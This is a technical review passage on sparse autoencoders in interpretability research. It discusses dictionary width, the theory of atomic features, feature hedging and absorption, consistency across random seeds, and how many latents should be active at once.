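Leask and colleagues think that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every task. They call the choice of width subjective, advise researchers to try several widths and keep whichever suits the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the search for features as looking for useful ways to divide activation space, in which any category can be divided again. On this view, width sets the level of detail, and no single level is correct.

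Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take the opposite view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a network has a fixed set of atomic features and that wider dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, splitting and absorption would be faults of dictionaries with too small a budget.

### The atomic theory

The theory rests on one postulate. If *f(x)* is the network's vector for input *x*, then

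$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

There are *M* atomic features. Feature *i* has a fixed direction *a*<sub>i</sub> and a strength *z*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), which is never negative, and at most *K* of the strengths are above zero on any input. *M* can be far larger than the number of dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. The postulate only requires them to be distinct enough that, for some constant γ > 0,

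$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\| \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

Two different lists of strengths then always give different vectors, because their difference has at most 2*K* non-zero entries and *A* cannot map it to zero.

The first theorem says when this description is unique. It assumes that the inputs are rich, which roughly means that every set of *K* features occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. Suppose another dictionary has *m* equally distinct entries, uses at most *k* at a time, and reproduces every *f(x)* exactly. Then

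$$k \ge K, \qquad (m,k) = (M,K) \Rightarrow \text{same dictionary}, \qquad m < M \Rightarrow k \ge 2K$$

No exact dictionary can use fewer entries at a time than the atomic one. An exact dictionary with the same total number of entries and the same limit on how many it uses at a time is the atomic dictionary in a different order. One with fewer total entries must sometimes use twice as many at once. The theorem does not cover dictionaries with *M* or more entries that allow more than *K* at a time, and nobody knows *M* or *K* for a real network.

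The richness assumption rules out compound latents. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue" and "square" always had a strength of 1, so a single "blue square" latent could replace them. If the two strengths vary independently, the inputs fill part of a plane instead of lying along one line, and no finite set of single directions covers that area.

Real dictionaries are probably much narrower than *M* and reproduce activations only approximately, so the theory needs a second result, the recovery principle. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and let *T(m)* be the sum of these shares over every feature after the *m* most common. A dictionary of width *m* contains a close match for feature *i* whenever

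$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary gets wider, *T(m)* shrinks and rarer features pass the test. The result assumes that the dictionary may use exactly *K* latents at a time, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that any two features sometimes occur apart.

The proof compares combinations of features. If a dictionary can reproduce every mixture of "tree" and "sidewalk", some pair of its latents must span the same plane as those two directions. Another pair must span the plane of "tree" and "car". The two planes meet only along the "tree" direction, so the latent that the pairs share must point in that direction.

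The guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so covering twice as many takes a dictionary four times as wide. In simulations with known features, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

### Why a small vocabulary adopts existing words

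Peng and colleagues explain the recovery principle with an analogy. Someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, the speaker then needs a second word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". That vocabulary is as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but it takes two words instead of one to describe a lone tree. Someone who has to describe varied scenes with a small vocabulary therefore does well to adopt existing words.

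If there is room for a third word, the speaker can add "sidewalktree" to "tree" and "sidewalk", and describe most days in one word instead of two. This is an improvement if every word used adds a penalty, which is how Leask and colleagues explain compound latents. If the only rule is a cap of two words, the compound gains nothing, because using a second word adds no penalty. The atomic theory uses a cap and was tested on TopK SAEs, whereas the GPT-2 dictionaries in the stitching experiments had a sparsity penalty, so each side may be right about the dictionaries it studied.

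The same difference explains an apparent conflict between Dorrell's result and that of Peng and colleagues. Dorrell penalizes a dictionary's total activation, and under Dorrell's condition an optimal dictionary cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador". Peng and colleagues use a cap instead, and prove a version of the recovery principle for hierarchies, in which a wide enough dictionary has latents for both the parent and its children.

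This version gives up part of the claim to a unique list. For any λ ≥ 0,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{lab}}\,a_{\text{lab}} = (z_{\text{dog}} + \lambda z_{\text{lab}})\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{lab}}\,(a_{\text{lab}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}})$$

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, but their "labrador" directions differ. The theory therefore determines when each feature in a hierarchy is active, but not its direction.

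### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, at nine widths doubling from 512 to 131,072. They counted a latent as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent of cosine similarity at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary.

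At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted through all five wider dictionaries. These are the highest rates among the three widths that the paper tabulates. At 512, 59% of the Gemini latents and 51% of the Nemotron latents persisted. At 32,768, the figures were 48% and 39%, even though those latents had to match only two wider dictionaries. In all but the narrowest dictionaries, common latents were clearly more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

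In a second test, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different text collections. The SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents from one collection to another. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. PCA directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, but PCA benefited from the same overlap. Still, PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions must be at right angles to each other and a small change in the data can rotate many of them at once.

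### Parent features that vanish and return

In the third test, Peng and colleagues looked for general and specific categories in the same dictionary, using word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they chose the latent that best detected it on half of the examples and scored that latent on the other half. At every level of generality, the average score was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

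Some general latents got worse before they got better. The table tracks the share of words with each longer prefix that activate the Gemini latent for words beginning with "a".

| Dictionary width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the words with those prefixes, an effect called absorption. The widest dictionary has separate latents for all four prefixes, and its general latent works again.

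Peng and colleagues explain this using the example of pets. A dictionary with one latent for cats and dogs learns a blend that is mostly "pet" and is active on both. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which reconstruct both animals perfectly but leave no latent for pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog". The two-latent solution also needs only one active latent per input, so a low limit on active latents favours it even when the dictionary has room for all three.

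The cap on active latents may be the main cause. In these experiments it rose with width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest. When the researchers allowed 128 in the narrow dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. The test therefore shows that a wide dictionary can hold parents and children together, but it does not show that extra width brought the parents back.

### What a match of 0.7 can hide

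The choice of models limits how far these results apply. A text embedding summarises a finished text, while most SAE research studies activations partway through a model's computation, one token at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

The threshold is also lenient, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. A wide dictionary that had replaced "blue" with "blue square" could then still meet the threshold for having kept "blue".

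Two stricter checks suggest that this accounts for only some of the matches. The first compares when latents are active. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5, below the minimum of 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required. With that minimum, 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 still persisted. The second check counts a pair only if neither latent has another partner above the threshold. It barely changed the results across text collections, where 25–57% of latents still matched.

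According to the theory, latents that do not persist are temporary mixtures that a larger budget would break up. One latent in the 4,096-wide Gemini dictionary responded to data transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and the researchers could approximately rebuild its direction from 17 latents in the widest dictionary. But the theory could explain almost any latent that disappears this way. It also does not predict how many latents should persist, so it fits 40% as well as 70%.

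### Curves that a dictionary tiles

Some features may be feature manifolds rather than separate items, meaning that their values lie on a continuous curve or surface, such as the days of the year arranged in a circle. A circle has no correct number of latents, because four, eight or 24 latents can all cover it by splitting it into arcs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

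They then asked how an SAE with *N* latents should divide them among features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*<sub>i</sub> and its loss is *L*<sub>i</sub>(*n*<sub>i</sub>) when it gets *n*<sub>i</sub> latents, the best division solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each, so the solution gives one to each of the *N* most common features. This is the atomic picture. A curve can use many more. Suppose that frequencies fall as *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup> and that each feature's loss falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. If β is greater than α, the number of features that get at least one latent still grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows more slowly:

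$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a tenfold increase in latents increases the number of features found only about sixfold. In one simulation with a single very common curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, because most of the remaining latents were used to represent the curve.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs tile curves in this way. When they varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, the SAEs did not tile the circle, and the loss soon stopped falling as the SAEs got wider. If real features vary in strength like this, curves may do little to keep wider SAEs from finding new features.

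Tiles can also be mistaken for atoms. Suppose a wide dictionary has 24 latents evenly spaced around a circle, 15 degrees apart. Every latent from a narrower dictionary of that circle then lies within 7.5 degrees of one of them, which is a cosine of at least 0.99. All of the narrower dictionary's latents would persist, although nothing in the network distinguishes them from other directions on the circle. The check for rivals would detect this, since each of these latents would have at least six possible partners in the wider dictionary with a cosine above 0.7.

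In reply to the argument from curves, Peng and colleagues picked twelve month-related latents from their widest Gemini dictionary and measured their activations on the 366 dates of a leap year. The activations alone reproduced circular structure, so a circle in the data is compatible with a list of separate features. It is equally compatible with tiling, because the month latents also divide the year into twelve arcs.

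### How much changes when only the random seed changes

Comparing two widths means training two SAEs, and two SAEs can differ even at the same width. Paulo and Belrose trained a pair with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

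Comparing SAEs from more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one SAE. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still appeared in none of the others, and many of these had clear meanings. Overlap fell as width or the number of active latents increased, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which fits the 94% match that Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width.

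Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds, which gives a baseline for their own results.

| Width | Latents matched in a reseeded SAE of the same width | Latents that persist in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At width 4,096, 27% of latents fail to persist in wider dictionaries, but 13% fail to reappear even in a dictionary of the same width trained with a different seed, so the seed may explain nearly half of the loss. At 32,768, it could explain almost all of it. The comparison is rough because a persistent latent needs a match in several dictionaries, which is harder, while each wider dictionary offers more candidates, which makes a match easier. A fair test would train several SAEs at every width and attribute to width only the disagreement between widths that exceeds the disagreement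 among SAEs of the same width.

Latents that vary with the random seed may still reflect consistent structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing these unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. There could then be a fixed list for the stable latents but no preferred axes for the rest of the space.

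Better training can reduce the disagreement. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. This is consistent with the 42%, since the average can be high even if many pairs fall below 0.7. Song and colleagues also show that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly and can recover the latent values behind each reconstruction. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, so they do not meet these conditions. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves consistency by tying each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction.

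The amount of training data also affects how closely dictionaries match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already good after 5 million. Wide dictionaries have more rare latents to learn, so some of their disagreement may reflect too little training. But the paper's proof that more data leads to matching latents relies on several assumptions, including the disputed one that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features.

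### An observation that would separate the two views

A decisive experiment would train several SAEs at each width, with the same number of active latents in all of them, and track the most frequently active latents from the narrower dictionaries into the wider ones. It would match latents by when they are active rather than by direction, because the atomic theory does not determine directions within a hierarchy. It would reject any match where another latent was also a plausible candidate.

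If the atomic theory is right, nearly all of these common latents should remain each time width increases, agreement on them between seeds should keep rising, and most of the added latents should represent rarer features. If width only sets a level of detail, more specific latents should keep replacing the common ones, and agreement between widths should remain lower than agreement between seeds.

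The closest existing result comes from the Gemini and Nemotron SAEs that allow 128 active latents. Of the latents at width 32,768, 39% for Gemini and 42% for Nemotron had a match at both 65,536 and 131,072. The comparison matched latents by direction and included both rare and common ones. Peng and colleagues did not retrain these SAEs with new seeds, so it is not yet known how many of the unmatched latents disappeared because the dictionary got wider.

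## How many features may be active at once

When Peng and colleagues let their narrow dictionaries use more latents on each input without changing the width, the general latents that had developed gaps worked again. Width limits the vocabulary an SAE has for describing all inputs, while the active count limits how much of that vocabulary it can use on one input. A dictionary of 12,288 latents has the same vocabulary whether it can use 32 or 128 at a time, but with 128 its description of each input can be four times as long.

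Researchers often treat the number of active features as a free choice between shorter descriptions and more accurate ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a dictionary has a correct number and that most released SAEs use too few. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that raising the number made many latents less reliable.

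### Three ways to set the count

The encoder gives every latent a score on each input, and a TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest. It usually sets any negative scores among those *k* to zero, so fewer than *k* latents may be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends this design partly because the researcher can choose the count directly instead of adjusting a penalty until the count is right. The drawback is that a simple input gets as many slots as a complicated one.

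Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, moved the limit from the single input to the batch, the group of inputs that the SAE processes together in training. With *n* inputs in a batch, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores wherever they occur. Theirs used one latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition:

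$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) : z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

Here *z*<sub>i,j</sub>(*X*) is the value of latent *j* on input *i* of batch *X*, so θ is the smallest value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. Barez and colleagues explain that, with this threshold, an input's active latents no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch.

A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent. Its loss puts a price on every active latent:

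$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The last term is λ times the number of active latents. Each threshold settles where activations just above it reduce the error by λ on average. The researcher therefore chooses λ and finds out afterwards how many latents are active. To get roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda set λ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2 Small, but to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma-2-2B.

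### Why too small a budget mixes features

Suppose a network has two features, 0 and 1, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Each is present on 40% of inputs, and both are present on 24%. Independent features would occur together on only 16%, so these two are positively correlated.

Now suppose the budget leaves no room for a latent for feature 0. The SAE has one latent, which fires with a value of 1 exactly when feature 1 is present, and it can add a constant to every reconstruction. Let *w* be the amount of feature 0 in the latent's direction and *c* the amount in the constant. The reconstruction then contains *c* of feature 0 when the latent is off and *c* + *w* when it is on. The guess with the lowest squared error is the average, so

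$$c = P(f_0 \mid \text{not } f_1) = \frac{0.16}{0.60} = 0.27, \qquad c + w = P(f_0 \mid f_1) = \frac{0.24}{0.40} = 0.60$$

$$w = P(f_0 \mid f_1) - P(f_0 \mid \text{not } f_1) = 0.33$$

The best direction for the latent is therefore feature 1 plus 0.33 of feature 0. A pure latent with the best constant, 0.40, has an average squared error of 0.240 along feature 0. The mixed latent reduces this to 0.213. Training minimises error, so it moves the latent away from the pure direction.

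The size and sign of the mixture depend on how often the two features occur together:

| Both present | *P*(*f*₀ given *f*₁) | *P*(*f*₀ given not *f*₁) | Feature 0 added to the latent | Error along feature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% of inputs | 0.60 | 0.27 | +0.33 | 0.213 |
| 16% (independent) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.213 |

In a real SAE, feature 0 may have its own latent, which fires on some inputs but is excluded on others by the limit on active latents. Mixing feature 0 into the other latent reduces error when feature 0 is present but its own latent is excluded. It increases error when both latents fire, because the reconstruction then counts part of feature 0 twice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that a little mixing still reduces error overall, because adding a small amount ε of feature 0 reduces error in proportion to ε in the helpful cases and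 increases it only in proportion to ε² in the other cases.

Their proof leaves out the constant. Without it, even independent features should mix, because nothing else can supply the average amount of the missing feature. The SAEs in their experiments did have a constant, and uncorrelated features did not mix (middle row of the table).

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

The same calculation applies when a dictionary is too narrow to have a latent for feature 0. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem in *Feature Hedging* and studied it in SAEs with one latent and two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common feature. The other feature was present on 20% of inputs, and the constant absorbed 0.2 of it.

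They then made the rarer feature occur only with the common one, in a fifth of the cases where the common one occurred. The formula predicts that the latent will contain 0.2 times as much of the rare feature as of the common one, and the trained latent contained about 0.25 times as much. When the rare feature was less likely to occur with the common one than without it, the latent contained a negative amount of the rare feature. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly despite the correlation.

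A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could also occur apart. In that case, a mixed latent sometimes fires on the rare feature alone, which increases the penalty. A negative component never makes the latent fire more often, so the penalty does not discourage it.

Narrower dictionaries have more hedging but less absorption. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The researchers subtracted the shift expected along random directions. Hedging fell steeply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero. In one case, a new latent represented stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that had contained the largest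 part of that feature was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages mostly use for such links.

A very low active count also increased this measure in BatchTopK SAEs, though far less than a narrow dictionary did. But the test adds latents without allowing more to be active at once, so it may miss much of the mixing that a low count causes.

The small nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption, but their narrowness causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that giving each nested dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better on several tests than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE. In a toy model, absorption and hedging nearly cancelled at the right weight, but only when the specific features were equally common.

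### A toy model with 11 active features

Nobody knows the true features in a language model or how many are present at once, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with artificial data. Their smallest model had five features, with two present on average, and feature 0 was correlated with each of the other four. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0 but none of one another's features. When they made the correlation negative, these latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0. With an average of fewer than 1.7 active latents, the latents hardly resembled the features.

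Negative correlations are especially worrying because most pairs of topics rarely occur together in ordinary text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger model had 50 features, with 11 present on average. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 11 active latents learned all 50. With 18 active latents, it learned many of the features but mixed others. With 5, every latent was wrong, and those for common features were the worst.

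The starting count also affected what the SAE learned. When the researchers started with a count of 20 and lowered it to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. A researcher who searches for the right count during training should therefore start with one that is too high.

### How an error plot can reject the correct dictionary

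Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and the design with the lower error at each count looks better. For the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary by hand and plotted it the same way. With five active latents, its error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with its mixed latents had an error of 2.73. The trained SAE also had the lower error at other counts below 11. This plot would therefore count against a training method that always found the correct dictionary.

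The errors in the plot are accurate. Five pure latents can't describe 11 features, and five mixed latents can capture part of what they miss by exploiting correlations. But lower error isn't evidence that the latents match the network's features.

This criticism applies only when too few latents are active, but that may be true of many published comparisons. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda compared designs at 16, 32 and 64 active latents and found that BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right number for that layer at 200 or more, though for a dictionary twice as wide. Some of BatchTopK's advantage could therefore come from mixing features more effectively.

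*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by the same two researchers, uses a larger set of artificial features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, but Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the lowest error. This result supports the criticism, though it also rests on artificial data.

### Estimating the right count from the decoder

Mixed latents tend to resemble each other because they share ingredients. Suppose the latents for features 1 and 2 each contain 0.33 of feature 0. If all three features are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.10 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average this similarity over every pair of latents in the dictionary:

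$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i \lt j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here *h* is the number of latents, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of latent *i*, and the sum counts each of the *h*(*h* − 1)/2 pairs once. The absolute value prevents positive and negative mixing from cancelling. In the 50-feature model, *c*<sub>dec</sub> was lowest at the true count of 11.

The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many counts of active latents. In both models, *c*<sub>dec</sub> rose sharply once the count fell below about 200. This bend, which they call the elbow, coincided with the best results on more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few latents at a time (sparse probing). Most of the released SAEs they surveyed had counts below 100.

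Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out counts that are too low than at picking the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve is nearly flat for a long stretch above 200, and its lowest point is somewhere in that stretch. The measure also agrees less well with sparse probing at high counts. They tested only a few layers of two small models and assumed that features are directions. They recommend using *c*<sub>dec</sub> alongside other tests where those are available.

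The best number of active latents may differ from one latent to another. With 750 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some latents appeared purer than at 200 while others appeared more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold separately, performed better at high counts. In the toy model, they also settled near the true count across a wide range of penalties λ, which suggests that penalizing active latents is safer than capping their number when the right number is unknown.

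The right number of active latents depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. When the researchers described the 50-feature data with only 25 latents, *c*<sub>dec</sub> was lowest near 7.6 active latents, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. An estimate of 200 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents therefore shouldn't carry over to a much wider or narrower one.

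The proof behind *c*<sub>dec</sub> assumes that the true features are at right angles, but a network might give related features, such as "dog" and "labrador", similar directions. A correct dictionary would then contain similar latents, and the dictionary with the lowest average similarity might not be the correct one.

### Why a larger count can make latents less reliable

Huang and colleagues measured the sensitivity of latents, meaning the probability that a latent active on a sentence stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with every combination of three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of *k*, using three random seeds for each. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The table averages results over the three widths for "rare" latents, which are active between 0.5% and 5% of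 the time.

| *k* | Chance that a rare latent survives a paraphrase | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary width made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest. Reconstruction improved as *k* grew, and in the widest dictionary the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. The setting with the lowest error also had the least reliable rare latents.

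Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding at the cutoff. A few latents usually have high, well-separated scores on an input, and many more have low scores that are close together. Raising *k* moves the cutoff from the first group into the second. They counted a near-tie when the scores ranked *k* and *k* + 1 differed by less than 0.01. In one example, a latent ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and cleared the cutoff by 0.022, but it ranked 155th on the paraphrase, so the SAE dropped it.

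A latent's distance above the cutoff does predict whether it drops out. Among the latents that the SAE with *k* = 128 selected, 94% of the one-eighth closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the one-eighth farthest from it. These figures seem to include selected latents that were never active because their scores were not positive. But the pattern also held in a test of only active latents from a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, where dropout fell from 62% near the threshold to 1.5% far above it.

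Crowding can't be the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues trained the SAE with *k* = 128 on 10 million tokens instead of 200,000, the share of near-ties fell from 66.5% to 54.0%, yet the sensitivity of rare latents also fell, from 0.793 to 0.585. Forcing a larger gap at the cutoff halved the share of near-ties but reduced sensitivity to 0.428 and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

### A repair that protects the ranking

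A more successful repair leaves the crowd in place and tries to keep the same latents above it. For each sentence *x* with a paraphrase *x′*, Huang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)}\left[\max\left(0,\ \gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right)\right]$$

*S(x)* is the set of latents active on the original sentence, *a*<sub>i</sub>(*x′*) is the score of latent *i* on the paraphrase, and *B(x′)* is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero for a latent whose score stays at least γ above those eight scores.

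The repair raised sensitivity for rare latents from 0.585 to 0.707 on the sentences used to choose the settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on 1,712 new pairs. Reconstruction error barely changed. The repair helped less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946, and made no clear difference in Gemma-2-9B.

The gain looks smaller after a further check, in which the researchers measured how often a rare latent active on one sentence was also active on a paraphrase of a different sentence. The repair raised survival on true paraphrases from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised activation on unrelated ones from 0.452 to 0.507. Most of the improvement in this check could therefore come from latents firing more readily on any sentence rather than tracking meaning more closely.

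### Whether the two findings conflict

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would raise the number of latents active at once in most SAEs, while Huang and colleagues found that raising it makes rare latents less reliable. The two teams measured different properties, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still stop activating when a sentence is reworded. A latent that mixes several features might even stay active more often, because each of those features can activate it.

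They also studied different models, and nobody has estimated the right number of active features for these GPT-2 dictionaries. If it is about 50, then *k* = 128 is too high, and both teams would advise lowering it. If it is about 200, then all three of Huang and colleagues' settings are too low, and there would be a real trade-off, because reliability fell as *k* approached the right value.

Several aspects of the paraphrase test could exaggerate the fall. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on single tokens but tested them on the average activation over a whole passage, which may contain weak traces of many features. They used 10 million training tokens, compared with 500 million for the SAEs used for the estimate of 200. The latents they call rare are also only relatively rare, because the test left out those active less than 0.5% of the time, which made up nearly three-quarters of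 the live latents in the widest dictionary with *k* = 128.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found the opposite effect of the active count. The researchers showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of the new passages on which it fired. Across 29 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with active counts from 20 to 200, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity at a given width. Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Both results held after they corrected for how often each latent fires. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, so most of the failures were not due to poor writing by the language model.

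A noisier comparison of seven SAE designs, including TopK, showed the same general trend with active count, so the type of SAE probably isn't the only reason for the disagreement. The choice of examples may matter more. Tian and colleagues took 10 of their 15 passages from those that activated the latent most strongly, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak.

An invented example shows how both results could be right. Suppose a latent needs a score of at least 4 to be active when *k* = 32 but only 2 when *k* = 128, and a paraphrase can lower its score by up to 1. A latent with a score of 4.5 can drop out at *k* = 32 but stays active at *k* = 128. A latent with a score of 2.5 is inactive at *k* = 32, so it doesn't count towards the average, but at *k* = 128 it is active and can drop out. The larger budget therefore keeps strong latents active under paraphrase, but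 it also adds weaker ones that a paraphrase can remove. Tian and colleagues would mostly see the first effect, and Huang and colleagues the second.

To find out, someone could train TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with 25 to 800 active latents, using several seeds and equal amounts of text. They would measure *c*<sub>dec</sub>, sparse probing and paraphrase survival in every SAE, then match individual latents across counts and compare activations of similar strength, with unrelated sentences as a baseline. If matched latents survive equally well or better as the count rises to 200, the fall that Huang and colleagues found comes from newly admitted weak activations. If the same latents become less reliable before the elbow, no single count gives both pure and stable latents. Starting with the 50-feature model, using small random changes in place of paraphrases,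 would take less work because its correct dictionary is known.

### Steering and auditing with one latent

Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. In the two-feature example, adding three units of the mixed latent's direction adds three units of feature 1 and one unit of feature 0. If the features are negatively correlated, it removes one unit of feature 0 instead, and the model may not use negative amounts of that feature. A latent in a real SAE could contain pieces of many features, including combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results, but they did not test this with a steering experiment.

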